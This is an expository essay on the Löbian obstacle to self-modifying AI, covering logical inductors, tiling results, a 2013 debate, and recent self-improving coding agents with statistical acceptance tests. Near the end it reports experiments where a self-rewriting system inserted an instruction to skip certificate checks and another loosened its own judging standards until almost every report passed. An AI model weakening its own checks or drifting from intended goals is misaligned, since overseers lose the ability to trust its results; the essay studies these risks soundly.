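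Traders can also profit from statements that the theory never settles. Suppose "C halts" costs 20 cents and "C never halts" costs 30 cents, where C is the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. Ten shares of each cost $5. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the shares are worth $10. Preventing this profit requires the two prices to add up to $1 in the long run, even if ZFC proves neither statement.

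Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for any theory whose axioms a program can list, and gave an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates the traders, limits their budgets, and combines them into a single trader, adding more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader has no reason to buy or sell.

Such prices might not exist if traders could follow any rule they liked. Suppose χ is now the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more will want to trade at every price. The definition therefore requires every trader to change its orders gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. If there is one such sentence for each day, the price of each sentence on its day gets so close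 to 50 cents over time that no trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below. This is similar to the 2013 solution, but now a program can calculate the prices.

The prices can also be accurate long before the proofs appear. Suppose a program that controls a valve always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general and each output takes far longer to compute than the last. For every input n, the statement "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. If the price of the statement for n were often well below $1 on day n, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying such statements and waiting for the proofs. So the price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof won't appear for another million years.

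### Betting on C

Suppose a logical inductor gets its theorems from ZFC, and ZFC is sound. Then C runs forever, but ZFC does not prove that it does. What probability does the inductor assign to "C never halts"?

The price of "C never halts" settles strictly between $0 and $1. It can't approach $1 because a trader with one dollar can bet on the opposite statement, "C halts". The trader buys one share when the price of "C halts" falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. Together the shares cost less than $1. ZFC never refutes "C halts", so as far as the theorems show, every share could still be worth $1. If the price of "C halts" approached zero, the trader would keep buying shares and its possible gains would have no limit. That price therefore stays above some positive amount, and the price of "C never halts" stays at least that far below $1. A trader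 who bets the other way keeps the price of "C never halts" above zero, but nothing ensures that it ends up particularly high.

The inductor does much better on questions that limit the number of steps or the length of a proof. Let f be any computable function, even one that grows as fast as a tower of n twos. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "C halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero as n grows, although nobody could run C for that long. If ZFC is consistent, the probability it assigns to a contradiction in ZFC among proofs of up to f(n) symbols also approaches zero. This is true even of an inductor that sees only the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory than ZFC.

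A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also pass this test, but it would be wrong about each inconsistent theory until then. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign a low probability to the nth theory's consistency by day n, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is very long.

An agent that needs a proof turns down the sponsor's prepaid bet that a program like C never halts. An agent that relies on the inductor's prices can accept the bet after enough days of trading, because it is very unlikely to have to repay the money within any period it plans for. If the agent wants a higher price for "C never halts" itself, it can add that statement as an axiom by conditioning on it. The resulting prices are those of a logical inductor for the stronger theory, but the agent needs some reason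 to accept the new axiom.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both become certain of every true universal claim as it sees more of the cases and have probabilities that are coherent in the limit. The simple program in the discussion of Lucas does something like the first, because it accepts every universal claim until a computation refutes it. So a market design that let the reasoner become certain that C never halts, just from watching it run, would have to give up something else.

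### Trusting later beliefs

A logical inductor has a limited kind of trust in itself. Suppose the agent in the greenhouse has a detailed computer model that takes a month to run, and today's price for "this setting keeps frost out in the model" is 60 cents. According to the self-trust theorem, the inductor's probability for this claim, given that next month's price will be above 95 cents, is at least about 95%. By another theorem, today's price is about equal to the price the inductor expects next month. If it expected the price to rise to 80 cents, today's price would already be about 80 cents.

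This is close to a reflection principle, but it replaces "T proves P, so P is true" with "I will later find P very probable, so P is very probable". The probabilistic version holds for ordinary statements without making all of them probable, whereas a theory that proved □P → P for every P would prove everything.

Let χ be the sentence "next month's price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". If we knew that the price would be 50 cents or more, χ would be false, so the inductor should not trust its later belief in χ. The theorem avoids this paradox by using a gradual threshold, which gives only partial weight to prices just above the limit. The probability of χ is about one half given that next month's price will be extremely close to 50 cents, but close to zero given that it will be exactly 50 cents.

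*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short account of the same work, describes this as "strong trust" in the inductor's own reasoning. But this is trust in the inductor's beliefs, and an agent that rewrites itself must also predict how its successor will act on them.

### From beliefs to successors

Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for an agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor. On every turn, the agent takes whichever of two actions, 0 or 1, has the higher expected utility. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions, but later actions matter less and less, so the proof rescales utility on each turn to keep the stakes from vanishing. The agent can also let another procedure, B, choose for k turns. Eisenstat proved that the expected gain from doing this shrinks to zero or becomes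 negative over time, so the agent learns that it has nothing to gain by replacing itself with B.

However, the agent must be able to work out B's actions quickly in advance. In the greenhouse, B could be a timer that opens the windows at fixed hours for ten nights, but not a thermostat, because the agent would have to simulate the whole greenhouse to predict the temperatures a thermostat would react to. B also couldn't use the inductor's own future prices. The result therefore doesn't cover the successors an AI would most want to build, whose choices it can't work out for itself.

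The number of turns, k, also has to stay fixed. The proof shows that the agent trusts itself for one turn, then for two, and so on. If k grew with time, there would always be new turns at which this trust had not yet become reliable. A commentary on the proof compares the agent to someone who could reach a distant island by swimming on, but stays on the shore for fear of deciding to stop partway.

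The theorem also assumes that the agent expects as much from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action that looks best, and that this would still hold if some of its past actions had been different. This assumption can fail in an environment that predicts the agent's choice and punishes it. It is also hard to justify for actions the agent never takes, probably including rewriting its own code, because the agent gets no feedback on them. The traders also need a record of the agent's past actions. If the agent forgets some of them, its later judgments may be a poor guide because they rest on less information than it has now.

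Other results avoid some of these problems by making the agent far more powerful. Christiano, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor developed reflective oracles, which let an agent reason probabilistically about agents like itself, but only by assuming that it can look up the outcome of any computation, including its own. In 2025 Abram Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem that assumes a coherent prior (the set of probabilities an agent starts with) and logical omniscience (knowing every logical consequence of what it knows). No program can have a coherent prior over all the statements of arithmetic, by the argument about consistent guessing. An omniscient agent that knows B's program and what B will observe also knows what B will do, so it doesn't have to trust B's reasoning. The theorem can still help to separate the problems, because any failure to tile under these assumptions would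 have a cause other than a lack of computing time.

### Demski's change of view

Demski is one of the few people still working on tiling, and he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that their solutions look less suspicious than the logical ones. He also finds it more natural to describe an agent as maximising expected value than as acting on proofs. He thinks it is better to prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties, and will keep them when it changes itself, than to try to prove that every action is safe. He would also check what happens when the assumptions of the proof are not quite true.

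I find the last of these reasons the most persuasive. Payor had to change his definition of a good program because no proof could cover every later decision. But the results so far don't show that probabilities are strong enough. Eisenstat's theorem covers only timers and the like, and Demski himself thinks tiling results are a long way from yielding concrete advice about real systems.

He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, and hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's lemma. The lemma states that if T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The assumption is that T proves "if T proves the reflection principle for P, then P is true". The proof is short:

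1. P → (□P → P) is true by logic alone, so T proves it.
2. By the first two conditions on □, T therefore proves □P → □(□P → P).
3. Together with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of □P → P.
4. Since T proves □P → P, it also proves □(□P → P).
5. By the assumption again, T proves P.

Suppose each program in a group cooperates if it finds a proof in T, of any length, of "if T proves that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". Let P be "everyone cooperates" and □P be "T proves P", so that each program searches for a proof of □P → P. If T proves □P → P, then every program cooperates and P is true. T can prove this from the programs' code, so by the lemma, T proves P. It follows that T also proves □P → P, so if T is sound, every program finds the proof and cooperates.

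FairBot cooperates because of Löb's theorem, whose proof needs a self-referential sentence and the third condition on □. Payor's proof needs neither, which leaves fewer assumptions to recreate for agents that use probabilities. This may be why Demski hopes Payor's proof will make this kind of cooperation more robust.

Demski is currently studying when one logical inductor should trust another. The self-trust theorem doesn't settle this, because it compares the prices of one market on different days. A successor might run a different market, with other traders and a different supply of theorems. Demski hopes the conditions for trust between such reasoners will eventually help explain when people can justifiably trust an AI.

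### How soon the guarantees apply

A proof that B is safe applies as soon as the agent finds it, but the theorems about logical inductors describe only what happens as the number of days grows without limit. There is no useful bound on how many days are enough. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and add that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

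A logical inductor can assign bad probabilities on any finite number of days and still meet the definition. For example, it could assign zero to every statement for the first billion days. So if all we know about an agent is that its beliefs come from a logical inductor, we know nothing about how good those beliefs are today.

Even beliefs that keep improving may not improve fast enough for a long chain of successors. Suppose an agent hands over to a new successor every day, and the handover on day n has a 1/n chance of going wrong, independently of the others. By day 101 the daily risk is below 1%, but the chance that every handover from day 101 to day 10,000 goes well is (100/101) × (101/102) × … × (9,999/10,000), which is 100/10,000, or 1%. If the risk on day n were 1/n² instead, the chance would be about 99%, however long the chain went on. The risk shrinks to zero in both cases, so a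 theorem about the limit doesn't distinguish between them.

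## Whether a real AI would meet the Löbian obstacle

Agents that act only on proofs have trouble approving their successors, and the known fixes either weaken the guarantee or leave open how soon it applies. This is a practical problem only if someone builds an AI that needs such guarantees. In a 2013 online discussion with Fallenstein and Christiano, who had both worked on the problem with MIRI, Steinhardt doubted that anyone would. Engineers have since built systems that rewrite parts of themselves, so there is now some evidence as well as arguments.

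### The 2013 exchange

Steinhardt objected that people seem able to predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument for why an AI should be different. He also argued that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although the general problem is undecidable. An AI could choose new versions of itself that such methods can handle, as with the table for the water tank.

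Fallenstein replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability, since it blocks even an exact copy of the AI. She also pointed out that Steinhardt's suggestion, to require a proof of safety for every change, relies on a step that the AI cannot take. Anyone who finds the suggestion reassuring believes that a change with such a proof really is safe, which is a reflection principle.

Steinhardt answered that a useful proof has to show what a particular program does, so the AI should not argue in such general terms. If the naive strategy fails, he would look for a better one in the existing literature before developing a new branch of logic to make the naive one work.

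This works for some changes. A commenter asked whether a careful safety module would really stop an AI from replacing one sorting method with a faster one. It need not. Both methods put every list in the same order, and this is easy to prove. If the AI only has to show that the new version is no worse than the old one, and speed doesn't affect which actions it picks, it can prove that both versions always act in the same way. It doesn't need to trust any proof that the new version will find. Even an exact copy would pass this test. (A, in the greenhouse, had the harder task of proving that B would keep the frost out.)

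But the test only covers changes that leave the AI's decisions unchanged. If a successor makes different, better decisions because it finds proofs the AI hasn't found, the AI needs some reason to think those decisions are good.

Fallenstein had such successors in mind. Suppose a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on until the millionth, which uses design principles that neither we nor the first AI understand. Nobody can draw up a table of what that machine will do. The best available argument that it is safe is that the AI before it builds only safe successors, because that AI was itself built by one that builds only safe successors, and so on back to the first. We would want to use this argument before switching on the first AI, and the first AI would need it before building the second, but it depends on trusting reasoning that nobody can inspect yet.

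Christiano agreed that people manage to trust their own future reasoning, but thought the problem still mattered because no known formal framework captures reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". We know that programs that search for proofs cannot establish this about themselves, and he thought that almost every other interesting way of reasoning is harder to prove things about. He would have accepted justified beliefs reached without proof, including by induction from experience, but nobody could describe formally how an agent should reach them.

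Steinhardt corrected this reading of his argument, saying that human reasoning seems so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorem that the theorems seem a strange place to start. Someone else replied that people don't notice the obstacle because they have no idea exactly which circumstances will lead them to believe something. The obstacle appears when we study systems that are weak but precisely defined.

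I think that reply concedes a lot. Today's neural networks are like people in this respect, because nobody can write down a theory whose theorems are the things a network will come to believe. An AI built this way would approve or reject its successor on grounds other than proof, so it would not get stuck halfway through one, but it would have no guarantee that its decision was right.

### A billion rewrites

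Fallenstein used a thought experiment to try to find the source of the disagreement. Somebody copies Steinhardt's brain into a computer, and the copy tries to become superintelligent by making billions of mostly small changes to itself while keeping its values. It uses careful human reasoning to decide which changes are safe. She expected the copy to end up with very different values, stop working, or notice how much confidence each change requires and give up on making billions of them. The only way she knew to reach that confidence was formally verified proof.

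Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he and Fallenstein differed on how likely it was that some kind of reasoning similar to ours would escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. He thought the existence of human reasoning made this likely. Fallenstein could imagine it, but didn't think it very likely.

In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein quantified the confidence a self-modifying AI would need in each rewrite. Suppose each rewrite goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n rewrites all go well is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 99% chance of success, pn has to be about 0.01, so with a billion rewrites, p must be about 1 in 100 billion.

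| Chance that one rewrite goes wrong | Expected failures in a billion rewrites | Chance that all of them go well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | Less than 10^-434 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 99% |

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the number of rewrites. An AI that changes itself 80 times needs a failure rate of only about 1 in 8,000 to reach the same 99%. A billion rewrites would take about 32 years at one a second.

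The calculation also assumes that a single failure can't be undone. If people keep old versions and notice the failure, they can restore one of those versions. So the figure of 1 in 100 billion applies to an AI that neither people nor the AI itself can still correct.

The remaining assumption is that failures are independent, and here proofs have an advantage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms describe the computer wrongly. If the AI justifies every rewrite by a proof from those axioms, all billion rewrites share this one risk, which does not grow with each rewrite. If the axioms are right, the AI can rely on every proof. One defender of the research described keeping the risk from growing in this way as its general aim, and added that a solution might do this without using proofs.

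### The martingale reply

Steinhardt agreed that the failures should not be independent, but would have used a supermartingale, a quantity in statistics that is never expected to rise from one step to the next.

Suppose a score R between 0 and 1 measures how close the AI is to losing its goals, with 1 meaning they are lost for good. The AI rewrites itself only if the expected value of R afterwards is no higher than its current value. If R starts at 0.01, its average over all possible futures never exceeds 0.01, however many rewrites there are. R is 1 in every future where the goals have been lost, so the total probability of those futures is at most 1%.

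For example, R might rise or fall by 0.001 at each rewrite, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 1. Any step could go the wrong way, but R has a 1% chance of ever reaching 1. The failures are correlated because they all happen in the few futures in which R has already risen far.

Steinhardt suggested that an AI could take a risk only when it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. R would then combine the danger to people with what the AI still doesn't know about the world and what people want.

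Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because everybody wants a chance of failure that does not build up, and the condition on R doesn't tell us how to achieve it. Steinhardt granted that it might be only a rephrasing, but thought a good one could suggest methods. In the interview, Fallenstein accepted that Steinhardt's idea allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but said the AI would still need extremely high confidence at most of them.

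She seems to be right. The AI has to know that the expected value of R doesn't rise, and its estimate may be slightly wrong. If R rises by an average of 1 in 100 billion per rewrite, a billion rewrites add 0.01, and the limit on the chance of failure doubles from 1% to 2%. So the method allows large swings in R, but any systematic error has to be as small as the failure rate in the original calculation.

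Fallenstein then argued that experiments cannot provide this confidence. Early on, the AI has to judge whether a rewrite will still lead to the intended results after it has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. It can't simulate that future without already having the resources it would have then. We need abstract reasoning about situations unlike any we can test, and formal proof was the only way she knew to be extremely sure of such reasoning.

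But a proof about those situations has to start from a description of them and of the goal, and nothing makes the chance of a mistake in that description as low as 1 in 100 billion, or even 1%. Fallenstein acknowledged part of this, noting that a proof covers an ideal computer and that the AI would need probabilities and error correction to handle problems like cosmic rays hitting a transistor. Engineers can manage such errors because they can measure how often they occur, but they can't measure the chance that a formal goal leaves out something people care about. A proof can stop a risk from growing over a billion rewrites, but it doesn't make the initial risk small.

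Fallenstein thought a realistic AI would use probabilities for most things and proofs mainly for its own code. She never expected it to prove that its actions have good results. She thought it might well rely on methods that had worked before for image recognition, where it can recover from a mistake. She would not accept past success as enough for the code that checks whether later rewrites keep the same goals, so the dispute is mainly about that code.

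Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that formal verification scales badly and takes many hours of human labour. She replied that future AIs would be able to do the tedious parts. The experiment in which Claude proved every lemma in the core of Iris supports her reply, although people had already written the definitions and lemmas.

### Self-improvement on benchmarks

The best-known recent system named after Schmidhuber's machine does not use proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool might improve a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

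Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, and only the program around it changes. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test runs and propose a new feature.
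3. Have the parent write this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were fairly ordinary. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a task, and have another language model choose the best one.

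The gains went beyond fitting the test. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the model used during evolution, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0%.

Some of the successful agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would have struggled to justify those steps. With an archive they do little harm, because a poor version can stay there as a starting point without replacing anything.

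Other systems go further. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure that makes the changes can itself be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses where to search next based on how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that an earlier system called SICA went from 17% to a peak of 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks after at most 15 edits to its own code. These figures come from the researchers who built the systems.

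None of these systems requires a proof before changing itself, so Löb's theorem does not slow them down. The main limits that Zhang and colleagues describe are computing power and the ability of the underlying model. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

### How much confidence tests can give

Test scores vary by chance, so accepting every change that scores higher is careless. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, studied agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. When an agent accepted any change with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not improvements. When changes had to pass a statistical test before being accepted, this fell to 2.78%. The agents that used the statistical test also had the highest average gain, 24.84 percentage points.

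This method limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted. That may be enough for test scores, since a later change can make up for a loss, but even one change that altered the AI's goals could be unacceptable. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. Each test gets a share of a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on. The shares shrink fast enough that they never add up to more than 5%.

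One of their tests uses a supermartingale, the tool Steinhardt recommended. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the new version will do better than the old one on the next example. The system accepts the change if the gambler's money reaches $40. If the new version is no better, the money is not expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Here the supermartingale measures the evidence for a change rather than the danger to the AI's goals, but the mathematics is the same.

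Statistical tests can even reach Fallenstein's 1 in 100 billion. Suppose a new version really scores 2 percentage points higher. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 59,000 fresh examples give a 90% chance of accepting it, with at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a version that is no better. Reducing that 2.5% to 1 in 100 billion takes about 215,000 examples, less than four times as many.

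So extreme confidence is possible without proof, as long as the question is about an average score on examples like those in the test. Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If a new version pursues a different goal in one situation in a million, 215,000 random tests have about an 81% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100 billion takes about 25 million tests. If the different goal shows only once the AI has powers that it lacks during testing, no number of tests will reveal it. This is Fallenstein's argument about the solar system.

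Wu and colleagues also prevent a new version from rewriting or bypassing the code that runs the tests, the test data and the record of the error budget. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive and the rule for picking parents likewise stay fixed. The AI never has to trust a successor's judgment about later changes, because the same outside checker evaluates them all, and people can decide for themselves whether to trust that checker.

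This avoids the Löbian obstacle by excluding the case where it arises. Wu and colleagues accept that a certificate issued under the old rules does not justify new rules, and that changing the checker would need a separate argument. A system that tried to improve its checker would be in the position Fallenstein described, unless people decided for it whether to make the change.

### Whether goals survive

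We can't tell from a higher test score whether an AI still has the goals its designers intended. Pu and colleagues mention an experiment in which an AI learned to play a game where it collected a coin at the end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still navigated the level skilfully but often ran past it. On the original levels, the AI would have scored the same whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

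This AI did not rewrite itself, but Pu and colleagues report a similar result for Hyperagents, which does. Researchers gave the system programming tasks that involved websites with untrusted security certificates. The part that writes the system's changes added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks.

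The checker can also deteriorate. In another experiment they describe, a system revised its skills together with the standards for judging them. Without fixed reference points, one measure of report quality ended up passing almost every report.

Zhang and colleagues gave a general warning that if the benchmarks leave out safety, the process could amplify undesirable behaviour from one generation to the next. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in a sandbox with time limits. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes to monitor such drift by combining several measures of how an AI's responses change, and to set the alarm level from the drift observed during a calibration period. The combined measure can detect only goals that already affect the responses.

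These results show that unwanted changes can pass from one version to the next even when the test results look fine, but they do not show that formal logic is needed to prevent this. Somebody who had thought of the certificate problem could have added a simple test for it, and a proof would have helped only if somebody had written the requirement down.

The experiments are also short compared with a billion rewrites. Pu and colleagues list runs of 15 edits, 20 or 40 rounds, two training cycles and 100 search steps. They cite the work on tiling agents and leave open whether systems based on language models would keep meeting behavioural requirements as they revise and reuse their own improvement procedures over longer periods.

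### What would settle the dispute

Fallenstein admitted in 2013 that she could describe toy models that run into the obstacle but not a real AI that does, because nobody could yet write down the kind of AI she had in mind. Engineers may now be able to test something closer to a real case by having an AI maintain a proof checker and accept each new version only with a formal proof that everything the new version accepts is true. If the AI kept rejecting useful versions for lack of a reflection principle, and the engineers had to keep adding axioms like those in the HOL4 work, the obstacle would be a practical problem. If the proofs succeeded because each new checker used the same logic and only ran faster, the result would support Steinhardt.

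The most informative experiment on systems that rely on tests would let one make many thousands of changes to itself, including to its own checker, while outsiders measured its goals with tests it never saw. If the goals stayed the same without any proofs, Fallenstein's claim that only proof gives enough confidence would look wrong, at least for chains of that length. If the goals drifted even though every change had passed its test, her case would be stronger. But the experiment would show that proofs are the remedy only if the drift stopped when the system required them.

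A theoretical result could settle part of the question too. Christiano wanted a formal account of how an agent can justifiably trust its own reasoning. The theorems about logical inductors provide some of this, but Eisenstat's result covers only successors whose actions the agent can work out quickly. If somebody extended it to successors the agent cannot predict, with a useful limit on the risk at each handover, that would show the obstacle is specific to agents that insist on proof. Fallenstein would be right to expect the problem to persist beyond the toy model if somebody proved that every reasoner of limited power faces a similar barrier, with or without proofs.

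People may also never need the answer. If people keep the checker fixed, or approve every change to it themselves, the AI never has to decide whether to trust a successor's reasoning. This depends on whether people can still understand the changes by then, and whether they are willing to wait for that review while a competitor skips it.
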